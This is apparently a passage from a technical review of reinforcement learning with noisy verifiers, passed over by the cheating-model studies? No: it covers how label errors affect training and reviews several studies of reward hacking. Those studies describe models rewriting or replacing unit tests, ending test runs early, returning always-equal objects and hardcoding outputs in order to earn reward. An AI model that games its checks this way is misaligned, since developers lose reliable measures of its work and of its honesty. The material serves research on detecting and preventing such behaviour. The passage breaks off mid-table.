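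Models often improve despite such errors. On the sharpening view, this is because a model that already has a skill may need only a rough signal to use it more often. But random errors also average out over many rewards, which would help a model learn even if it had no skill to begin with. Tolerance of wrong rewards therefore supports the sharpening view only where it exceeds what averaging predicts.

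### How random errors average out

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, and its errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7, so learning slows down but keeps its direction. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the general formula:

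average reward = false-positive rate + (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate) × true reward

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the first term cancels. The expression in brackets is the gap, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J. Right answers receive more reward on average than wrong ones whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1.

This argument doesn't depend on pretraining. If one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another pays out 10% of the time, a gambler will find the better one without knowing anything about slot machines. But the gambler has to try both, just as the model has to produce some right answers.

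Training can improve a model's accuracy even when most rewards go to wrong answers. If the model in the example answers 5% of attempts correctly, then 4% of all attempts are right answers that earn a reward and 9.5% are wrong answers that earn one, so about 70% of rewards go to wrong answers. Training still favours right answers because each one is eight times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong answer.

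Noise slows learning more on difficult prompts. Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO, the difference between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. With the same error rates, noise reduces this difference by 30% at a 50% success rate (from 2 to 1.41) and by 55% at a 5% success rate (from 4.59 to 2.05). The reduction is larger at 5% because false positives on so many wrong answers make the rewards much more variable.

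Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the speed of learning but not the final accuracy, if J is positive and there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy. In the earlier example, a behaviour with a 0.1% share rose to 96% when beta was 0.1. If noise cuts the reward gap from 1 to 0.7, the behaviour's weight is 0.001 × exp(7), or about 1.10, and the weight of everything else is 0.999. The behaviour's share then stops at about 52%, however long training continues.

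### Testing the threshold

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the results of the unit tests. They trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty and repeated each condition five times. The base model solved about 12.8% of new problems:

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Accuracy after training | Change (points) |
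|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory. The gain at J = 0.7 was 73% of the gain with perfect rewards, close to what a proportional slowdown would produce. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up with training on perfect rewards, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly large for such a small negative gap. Rad and colleagues suggest the model may have started writing answers that exceeded the length limit, which count as wrong and would have made J more negative.

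With J at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The advantage formula gives a likely reason. At a success rate of 12.8%, a verifier that rejects 70% of right answers rewards few answers, but all of them are right. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives most of its rewards to wrong ones. By this formula, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by about 1.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

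*Checking the Checkers* summarises work by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for whole questions at a time. With 40% of the questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with no rewards flipped. With 50% flipped, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts for J = 0.

When a question's reward is flipped, every rollout for it receives the opposite of the correct reward, so errors can average out only across questions, through the weights that the network uses for all of them. If 60% of the questions reward sound reasoning and 40% penalise it, training still favours it overall, provided the model learns something general from each question and does not just memorise its answer.

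### Replacing labels with the model's own mistakes

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of error that is harder to average out. For a share of the 2,048 training problems, the team replaced the reference answer with the model's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts. They then used GRPO to train Qwen models and instruction-tuned Llama models, ranging from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics, science, and two algorithmic puzzles (the graph tasks) that the team expected to be uncommon in pretraining data.

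Most models did about as well with up to 30% wrong labels as with correct ones. In mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% wrong labels. The Llama models did worse in both subjects once half the labels were wrong, and so did the Qwen models on the graph tasks.

Tolerating 70% wrong labels seems to contradict the 50% limit for random flips, but a wrong label does less harm than a flipped reward. A flipped question rewards every wrong answer, while a wrong label rewards only one of them. Suppose that a share g of the labels are wrong and that each matches a share q of the model's wrong answers. The verifier then rejects a share g of right answers and accepts a share g × q of wrong ones, which gives:

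J = 1 − g × (1 + q)

If q is 0.3, J stays positive until about 77% of the labels are wrong, so averaging across problems could preserve the direction of learning when 70% are wrong. But J would then be only 0.09, so progress should be very slow, and averaging alone does not easily explain why Qwen kept its gains. Rahman and colleagues also found that Qwen models still improved when almost all the labels were wrong. J is negative in that case, so something other than the correctness of the rewards must have helped.

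### How fast the model fits its training problems

Rahman and colleagues link tolerance of wrong labels to how soon the training reward stops rising. They define saturation as the first step at which the reward reaches 99% of its maximum. They measured it by training the models on only eight problems with correct labels:

| Model | Task | Saturation step | Effect of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
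| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | Gains hold up to 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | Gains hold up to 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | Gains hold up to 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | Gains hold up to 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph tasks | 150 | Worse from 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | Worse from 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | Worse from 50% |

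The team's explanation is that models with weaker pretraining in a subject memorise the answers, while models with stronger pretraining learn methods that transfer to new problems. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever share of the labels was wrong, so Llama seems to have fitted wrong answers as easily as right ones. When another language model judged the reasoning behind correct mathematics answers, it found that Llama's reasoning supported the result much less often than Qwen's.

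Memorisation would also lower the threshold in the formula. As a model learns the wrong labels, more of its wrong answers match them, so q rises. When q reaches 1, J becomes zero at 50% wrong labels, about where Llama started to do worse. This is only a possible explanation, because Rahman and colleagues did not report q.

Saturation speed doesn't cleanly separate the cases where training tolerates wrong labels from those where it doesn't. Qwen2.5-Math-7B saturated at step 150 on the graph tasks and tolerated wrong labels poorly, while Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated at step 161 in science and tolerated them well. Eleven steps can hardly explain that difference. The two models also differ in size and specialisation, and the tasks differ in more than how often they appear in pretraining data.

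The team tested the role of pretraining more directly on Llama-3.2-3B-Base. They pretrained one copy further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left the other unchanged. They then fine-tuned two versions of each copy on 43,500 problems, one with full reasoning and one with only final solutions. In reinforcement learning with 70% wrong labels, neither version of the unchanged copy improved meaningfully. Among the versions with extra pretraining, the one fine-tuned on full reasoning improved the most, and the one fine-tuned on final solutions improved modestly.

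This is good evidence that pretraining affects what a model can learn from noisy rewards, but it is less clear that pretraining specifically improves tolerance of noise. The comparison does not include matching runs on 2,048 correct labels, so the extra pretraining may have made reinforcement learning more effective regardless of label quality.

### The cost of wrong labels

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) argues that earlier studies overestimated this tolerance because some of their "wrong" labels were right. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 labels from the dataset Shao and colleagues had used, which consists of Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers marked incorrect, and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise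 an equivalent expression.

They cleaned the dataset in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the correct answers it could find for each problem.
2. A program compared each supposedly wrong label with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that the program had missed.
4. The researchers checked 100 cases by hand, improved the instructions to GPT-5 and repeated the process with a new sample.

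The last sample of 100 contained no mistakes, so the true error rate is probably below 3%. The process removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. Rahman and colleagues don't describe a similar check on their own replacement labels, so some of those labels may also have been right. If 16.4% of them were right, the nominal 70% share of wrong labels would really be about 59%.

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different shares of wrong labels. Compared with correct labels, 10% wrong labels lowered the average benchmark score by 1.5 points, and 100% lowered it by 9.8 points (9.0 on MATH-500). With all the labels wrong, the model scored about the same as, or lower than, one trained with a reward for format alone. When the labels were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model became worse than it had been before training.

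Wrong labels also reduce the model's range. When trained with every label wrong, the model beat the base model at one attempt per problem but trailed it by up to 6.1 points when both had several. Zhu and Kang attribute this to the labels being wrong answers the model was already likely to give. It earned rewards easily, averaging 149% more during training than with correct labels, and training made its existing mistakes more common.

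Wrong labels made training less effective, but the model's single-attempt accuracy still rose somewhat even when all the labels were wrong, so "destructive" is too strong a word for most of these results. The cleaning may also matter less than the paper suggests. Wrong labels reduced the gain on MATH-500 by about 5 points in the original experiment by Shao and colleagues, compared with 9 here, and some of that difference may come from other changes to the training, such as batch size and learning rate.

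*Checking the Checkers* reconciles this paper with more optimistic ones by pointing out that those studied random flips, while this one studied the model's own mistakes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rahman and colleagues also used the model's own mistakes. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as tolerance. One team asks whether the model still improves, and the other asks how much accuracy it loses compared with training on correct labels. A loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise is compatible with the claim that training survives moderate noise.

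### Why better algorithms did not help

Zhu and Kang also tried five algorithms that might cope better with noise than plain GRPO, using data with 50% wrong labels. Some correct for bias in the updates, some discard groups in which every rollout has the same reward, and some change how clipping works. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels, and none consistently beat GRPO trained on the same noisy labels.

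One of the five was a correction that Cai and colleagues had designed for faulty verifiers. The simpler of their two corrections subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. With the error rates in the first example, a reward of 1 becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 1.29, and a reward of 0 becomes about −0.14. On average, a right answer then earns exactly 1 and a wrong answer exactly 0. GRPO's normalisation would undo this correction, so Cai and colleagues apply it after normalising.

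The version that Zhu and Kang tested adjusts the updates instead of the rewards and needs only the false-negative rate. It failed even though they gave it the true noise rate. Both corrections assume that errors are independent of the question and the answer. Wrong labels violate this assumption because the same wrong answer to a mislabelled problem earns a reward every time. A correction based only on the overall error rate can't identify the mislabelled problems.

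Accidental labelling mistakes in real datasets have similar effects, including in large models. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the original data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower.

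### Whether tolerance supports the sharpening view

Averaging predicts that training will survive random errors on any task where J is positive and the model sometimes answers correctly. If the sharpening view explains this tolerance, the tolerance should be greater where pretraining is strong. Rahman and colleagues found differences between models and subjects that fit this second prediction. Differences in starting success rates are unlikely to explain the results, because the team chose problems separately for each model, with roughly equal numbers at every level from 1 to 15 correct answers in 16 attempts.

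Some experiments with random errors suggest the same thing. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. J was still 0.4, so averaging predicts only slower learning. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. That study used a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in one test, so those settings may partly explain the drops.

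Even so, a benefit from strong pretraining does not show that reinforcement learning only brings out existing skills. Good pretraining could also help a model learn a new method, by giving it component skills to combine or by making a general solution easier to learn than a list of answers. None of these experiments tested whether the base model, given many attempts, could already solve the problems that the model newly solved after training.

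A better test would train models that had different pretraining but the same initial success rate on a task, using the same rates of random reward errors. If the models tolerated these errors equally well, that would favour the explanation that random errors average out. If the model whose pretraining better prepared it for the task tolerated more errors, that would show that pretraining matters.

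The improvement when every label is wrong is stronger evidence of elicitation, because averaging should then make accuracy fall. As with the wholly random rewards, the model must be gaining something from training that does not depend on correct labels. Zhu and Kang's comparison with the format-only reward suggests that this gain is mostly better formatting, which is a much narrower kind of elicitation than bringing out hidden mathematical ability.

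### Errors that a model can repeat

Averaging works only if the model can't influence when an error occurs. If an error depends on a feature of the answer, such as a particular phrase, the model can learn to repeat that feature. Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of right answers at random and accepts wrong answers only when they contain that phrase. At the start, 50% of all answers are right, and 1% are wrong but contain the phrase. The false-positive rate is only 2%, so J is 0.78 and the verifier looks reliable.

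But the phrase gets a reward of 1 every time, while right answers get 0.8 on average. Under the ideal reweighting rule from the beginning, accuracy first rises to about 93% as right answers and the phrase replace the other wrong answers. The phrase becomes as common as right answers after about 20 units of time. After 40 units it is about 60 times as common, and nearly every answer is a false positive. If the verifier had accepted every right answer, the ratio of the phrase to right answers would not have changed. Random false negatives can therefore make a repeatable false positive more dangerous.

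*Checking the Checkers* describes experiments by Egashira and colleagues that show the same pattern. On arithmetic tasks, the model reached only 0.6% accuracy when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When a trigger earned a reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Consistently rejecting some correct answers also changes behaviour. For example, when a checker rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

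Some repeatable errors do not come to dominate training. A wrong label rewards the same wrong answer each time its problem appears, but it teaches the model nothing it can use on other problems, so the damage grows gradually with the number of wrong labels. In another study in the review, weak tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on new problems hardly changed. False positives, meaning wrong programs that passed the tests, did not become more common over 800 steps, so the model had apparently not found a general way to produce them.

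The overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well a verifier will work in training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, although 81% accuracy would normally give a positive J if right and wrong answers were about equally common. The review concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier makes mistakes than on whether the model can find and reproduce them.

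## Exploits planted before reinforcement learning begins

A model can learn to repeat a verifier's error only after the model has produced an answer that triggers the error. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward without doing the intended task, and they call each way of doing so an exploit. If the sharpening view is right, a model that already knows an exploit should adopt it quickly once it earns reward, while a similar model without that knowledge should not. Several teams have tested this by teaching models an exploit before reinforcement learning. Their results mostly match the prediction, but they provide much less evidence about where exploits come from in ordinary training.

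### An arithmetic game with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the number game Countdown into a small programming task. The model receives two files and returns edited versions of both. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the function that checks the answer. With the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, an honest model could fill in the blank with 83 − 96/6 − 10. A model could also cheat by changing the target to a number that is easier to reach, or by rewriting the check so that it accepts any answer.

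The team scored each answer in two ways. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the model trains on it together with a reward for correct formatting. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem, and the team used it only for measurement. An answer that earns the proxy reward but not the true one counts as cheating. In most programming tasks, cheating can't be counted this exactly, because it is much harder to check whether a program does what it should.

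Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters directly with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The loophole was easy to see, because the models were asked in the prompt for both files and told that only a passing test would earn a reward. Even so, most of the models did not learn to exploit it in five passes over 4,000 problems.

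### About 190 cheating examples

The team then fine-tuned the six honest models, before reinforcement learning, on example solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that sometimes cheated without being told to. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it altered the test or made the test always report success. The team kept every answer that passed the test, which is a common way to filter training data. This left 15,599 examples, of which about 1.2%, or some 190, contained cheating.

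After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but most started to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, the Qwen2.5 model cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most likely token, and on 85.0% when it sampled tokens at a temperature of 1.

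A control run shows that the cheating examples, not fine-tuning in general, caused this. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same data without those examples, then repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the share of problems the model really solved rose to about 78%.

A rough calculation shows why so few examples could matter. Each training step used 256 rollouts, eight for each of 32 problems. A model that cheated as often as o4-mini would do so in about three of them. An exploit with a probability of one in a million per rollout would have only a 2.5% chance of appearing at all in the first 100 steps. The paper describes the models' real starting rates only as nearly zero. Whatever they were, priming just had to make the exploit common enough to appear in some rollouts.

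The examples also showed o4-mini cheating on problems it could not solve. A model that copied this habit would tend to cheat on difficult problems, where GRPO reinforces each success strongly because few other rollouts earn a reward.

As cheating spread in the two worst-affected models, they solved fewer problems honestly. This usually happens when an exploit can be repeated. Rewriting the check earns reward every time, while an honest attempt earns it only when it succeeds, so the exploit can replace honest work even in a model that is fairly good at the task.

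### The form of the exploit and the dose

Fine-tuning seems to have taught Qwen2.5-7B a particular exploit as well as a tendency to cheat. The primed model altered the check in nearly all its cheating answers, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target instead. On the problem with a target of 57, it wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which equals 175, and changed the target to match. The two models also differ in size, so a comparison of the same model with and without priming would be more convincing.

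The effect extended beyond the planted exploit. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models, without further training, on HumanEval programming problems presented in the same two-file format. Among the Qwen2.5-7B solutions that passed the visible tests, cheating accounted for 3% with the original model and 38% after training on the Countdown task. On these problems, the model typically cheated by writing the expected outputs into its program, a method unlike the planted exploit.

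The team concludes that the models learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. Another language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial, so some of the original 3% may be its mistakes. If the figure is accurate, the model already cheated this way occasionally, and training on a different exploit made it do so more often.

To measure the effect of the dose, the team fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of exactly 2,000 examples and varied the share that cheated. Cheating began earlier with larger shares. These are the approximate rates it reached during reinforcement learning:

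| Model | 5% cheating examples | 10% or 20% cheating examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

The Llama results fit a simple sharpening account, in which a higher starting rate should make an exploit that always earns the reward spread sooner without changing its final rate. The Qwen results fit less well, since the lowest dose also led to a lower plateau. This may be because a model that learns to solve most problems honestly has fewer chances to learn to cheat, since GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout for a problem earns the reward.

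Results from Qwen2.5-3B give some support to this explanation. The model reached a cheating rate of about 60% without fine-tuning, but only 19% after fine-tuning on 100 cheating examples and 1,900 correct ones. The correct examples may have improved its arithmetic enough to make cheating less advantageous. Priming data can apparently reduce cheating as well as cause it, depending on the mix of examples.

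The share of cheating examples also seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on a set of 15,599 examples that included about 190 cheating ones, but reached 80% after training on a set of 2,000 that included 100. The first set also contained about eight times as many correct solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share.

### Knowledge from prompts and documents

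Fine-tuning a model on cheating answers gives it practice in cheating as well as knowledge of how to cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave Claude models only the knowledge. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes their two methods: explaining the exploits in the prompt during reinforcement learning, and training the model beforehand on synthetic documents that mention them, such as invented news articles and research papers. The models learned to use the exploits when these earned rewards on programming tasks.

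Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on open models, using Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were programming-contest problems, excluding any that a strong commercial model could solve in one attempt. The verifier had three weaknesses. A program could end the test run before it recorded a failure, return an object that counts as equal to any answer, or change how the test results were reported.

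In the first set of runs, the prompt described the three exploits and included an instruction not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most settings of the KL penalty.

In the second set, the team trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, then on ordinary instructions, and removed the descriptions from the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the trained models mentioned the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On programming tasks without hints, the trained models used the exploits very rarely and the original models never did. Reinforcement learning then made the exploits common in both Olmo models, in both runs of each, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat.

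In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested the same three exploits at Meta with two Qwen2.5-Coder models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The problems were so hard that the models could solve almost none without cheating. The team counted an answer as cheating only if its code contained one of the exploits, passed the weak verifier and failed a stricter one. All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits, and all four also learned to cheat after training on about 47,000 documents.

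Hu and colleagues used documents that described the exploits as misaligned behaviour, and they removed examples that mentioned the exploits from the instruction data. The models still began using the exploits once doing so earned reward, so knowing about them was enough, without any suggestion that developers would approve.

Hu and colleagues also tested the documents and the reinforcement learning separately, using Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Copies given only one of the two rarely passed even the weak verifier, so both were apparently necessary for frequent cheating within the 500 steps of training. These controls were part of a study of whether cheating spreads between models, and the paper does not include full training curves for them.

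| Study | Models | Exploits described in the prompt | Documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | Learned | Learned |
| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | Learned | Did not learn |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B and 14B | Learned | Learned |
| Hu and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | Learned | Learned |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Learned | Learned |

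The two methods can also reinforce each other. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program could not earn the reward. The prompt described the exploits, but some runs did not learn to use them within 24 steps. Jose and Stastny then trained copies of the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Nearly all the runs from these copies were cheating after 10 to 15 steps, or about 40 to 60 problems. Runs that learned to cheat reached a cheating rate of about 100% with or without the documents.

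As in the dose experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, the preparation changed when and how reliably cheating spread, but not its final level. The documents supplied both information about the exploits and approval of them, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Approval may have had the larger effect here, since the prompt already described the exploits.

### Instructions not to cheat

When prior knowledge makes an exploit available, telling the model not to use it may not prevent cheating. Hu and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt, from one that asked the model to cheat to one that associated cheating with dangerously misaligned AI. The two prompts that prohibited cheating delayed it and modestly reduced it, but did not prevent it in any of the four models. Golechha and colleagues found the same order in Olmo 3 7B, which learned to cheat under all six prompts they tried, soonest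 when the prompt encouraged cheating and latest when it discouraged it.

The sharpening view explains this well. An instruction can make an exploit rarer at the start, but training can still reinforce it whenever it appears. To prevent that, an instruction would have to keep the exploit out of every rollout, and the prompts in these experiments did not.

### Which exploit spreads

The experiments with documents also show that learning about an exploit does not determine whether a model will use it. Hu and colleagues generated the documents from the same seven statements for every model, but the models ended up using different exploits. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test run early. The 7B Qwen model also did this, but it started later and did it less often. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly changed how the results were reported.

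All three exploits earn the same reward when they work, so the reward alone does not explain these preferences. Different starting rates could explain them, because plain GRPO favours the most common of several equally rewarded behaviours. Hu and colleagues do not report how often each model used each exploit before reinforcement learning, so their results cannot confirm this. Another possible explanation is that some exploits may be harder for a particular model to carry out correctly.

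The Qwen models also learned to cheat by writing the expected test outputs into their programs. Training rewarded this exploit even though it was not one of the three that the researchers had planted.

### Models that do not take up the exploit

Llama-3.1-8B was the clearest exception in the Countdown experiments, with a cheating rate that stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning despite the priming. The cheating rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B also stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining or later tuning might explain this, but they did not test it.

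Llama-3.1-8B's resistance to cheating is probably not fixed, because the model learned to cheat in both of Hu and colleagues' experiments. Their problems differed in offering almost no rewards for honest solutions, so an exploit could easily be the only success in its group. They also sampled 16 or 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight, which gave a rare exploit more chances to appear. Khalifa and colleagues did not report trying a larger share of cheating examples on this model. The smaller Llama model had also looked fairly resistant until a larger share raised its cheating rate to 80%.

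GPT-OSS is a different case, because it did not learn to cheat after training on the documents alone, even though they had taught it about the exploits. Both versions could evidently carry out the exploits, since they learned to cheat when the prompt described them, and also when the team accidentally combined the documents with that prompt. After training on the documents alone, the models were probably not inclined enough to try the exploits.

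A model can explain an exploit when asked, yet use it too rarely for reinforcement learning to find it. If such an exploit is called "latent", the word describes something closer to a component skill than to the complete behaviour. The best predictor of whether training will reward an exploit is therefore how often the model uses it in rollouts on the training tasks, rather than how well the model answers questions about it.

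The difference between GPT-OSS and Olmo could also come from their earlier training. Golechha and colleagues started from Olmo copies that had not been instruction-tuned, but they had to use the finished versions of GPT-OSS. OpenAI's training may have made those models less likely to try an exploit without encouragement. Testing this would require a copy of GPT-OSS from before that training, which the team did not have.

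### From planted exploits to ordinary training

Planting an exploit ensures that the model knows it before reinforcement learning begins. If the exploit then spreads quickly, prior knowledge was enough for rapid spread under those conditions. Otherwise similar models without the planted knowledge mostly did not learn the exploit in the same number of steps, which strengthens this conclusion. This supports the sharpening view for these particular behaviours, because reinforcement learning greatly increased the use of exploits that the model already used occasionally.

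Results with planted exploits do not establish that exploits in ordinary training come from pretraining. Two Qwen models, for instance, learned to cheat at Countdown without being shown any examples. Qwen2.5-3B may have occasionally changed the target before reinforcement learning, perhaps because it had seen similar edits in its pretraining data. Or it may have combined two ordinary skills, editing a number and calculating a sum, in a way it had practically never done before. Sampling the model many thousands of times on the training problems before reinforcement learning would help distinguish these possibilities, but Khalifa and colleagues do not report such a test.

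In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) planted 14 ways of fooling a judge in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they left these out, they saw no exploitation in 300 steps. They acknowledge the same limitation, that planting does not represent how such patterns arise spontaneously.

The amount of text about exploits also differs from what a model would normally encounter. Golechha and colleagues trained on about 150 million tokens of documents written to teach three exploits, with no ordinary text mixed in. In normal pretraining, any descriptions of these exploits would make up a tiny share of the data and compete with everything else the model learns. We therefore can't tell from a strong effect of concentrated documents how much effect a few scattered web pages would have.

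The 1.2% dose in Countdown-Code is more realistic, because nobody planted those examples. A stronger model produced them on its own, and a filter kept them because they passed the test. The same could easily happen whenever developers fine-tune one model on another's successful answers. The exploit would then be present before reinforcement learning, which fits the sharpening view, but it would have come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

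Olmo 3 would allow a more direct test of pretraining's role, because its developers have published the training data and copies of the model from every stage. Researchers could search the data for descriptions of an exploit, train one copy with those documents and another without them, and then reward the exploit in both. If only the first copy learned the exploit, that would link it to naturally occurring text. If both learned it equally fast, the descriptions would not explain it, although the model might still have built the exploit from ordinary programming skills.

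## Exploits that training finds from a rare start

When nobody plants an exploit, it has to appear in a rollout by chance before training can reward it. This happened with two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on Countdown, and other teams have since seen it in larger programming tasks. Some models were exploiting a loophole within about 100 steps, while others hardly learned to use one. The sharpening view explains part of the difference, because an exploit tends to spread sooner if the base model already uses it more often. But the timing also depends on how often honest solutions succeed, how many rollouts are sampled, and how much a reward on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others.

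### A test the model can replace

Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda built a loophole into 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. They tell the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its program, but they don't show the function or say that the model can change it. If the model defines its own run_tests() in its answer, that function replaces the real one. The model can then earn the full reward with a test that any program would pass.

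They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 256 rollouts per step, 16 for each of 16 problems. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the problems honestly and used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. After 80 to 100 steps, it was exploiting the loophole regularly. After 200 steps, it cheated on about 79% of new problems, and on another 14% it wrote a correct program but replaced the test anyway. Models trained without the loophole almost never cheated.

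The exploit was therefore latent in the sense that a thousand or so samples from the base model would probably include it. At 0.09%, an attempt should appear about once every four steps, so most of the 80 steps went into making the exploit common after the model had first found it.

### The time to find an exploit and the time to spread it

The reweighting rule from the opening section gives a rough estimate of how long this growth should take. Suppose an exploit always earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns it 30% of the time. The exploit's odds are its probability divided by that of honest work. Under the ideal rule, the natural logarithm of these odds grows by 1 − 0.3, or 0.7, per unit of time. An exploit that starts in 0.1% of rollouts has odds of 1 to 999, so its log odds start at −6.9. They reach zero when the exploit appears in half of all rollouts, which takes 6.9/0.7, or about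 9.9 units of time.

If honest work succeeds 90% of the time, the logarithm grows by only 0.1 per unit and the same growth takes about 69 units. The wait for the exploit to appear at all is a separate calculation, shown here for 256 rollouts per step:

| Starting share of rollouts | Growth to half, honest work succeeds 30% of the time (units) | Growth to half, honest work succeeds 90% of the time (units) | Average wait for first appearance (steps) |
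|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 46 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 69 | 4 |
| One in 100,000 | 16 | 115 | 390 |
| One in a million | 20 | 138 | 3,900 |

The units don't convert directly into training steps, because the learning rate and other settings determine how far each step moves the model. But making an exploit a hundred times rarer, from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, multiplies the wait by almost 90 while adding only about two-thirds to the growth time.

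The wait also depends heavily on luck. At a rate of one in 100,000, about a tenth of runs would produce the exploit within 41 steps, and another tenth would still not have produced it after 900 steps. Two runs with the same settings could therefore seem to come from quite different models.

Rare exploits probably take longer to grow than the ideal rule predicts, because real policy-gradient updates change rare behaviours more slowly. In the two-behaviour model that Rad and colleagues analysed, with GRPO's normalisation, a behaviour with a small starting share p takes about 2/√p units to reach half of all rollouts if only that behaviour earns reward. Halving the starting share lengthens that time by about 41%, whereas under the ideal rule each halving adds a fixed 0.7 units.

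### Measuring the effect of the starting rate

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a cheap way to test this. The company asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and gave a hidden reward for one particular word, using a different word in each run. Each run lasted 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step. The last two columns below give the predictions of the ideal rule and the GRPO version, both scaled to match the result for "midnight":

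| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it | Ideal rule | GRPO version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
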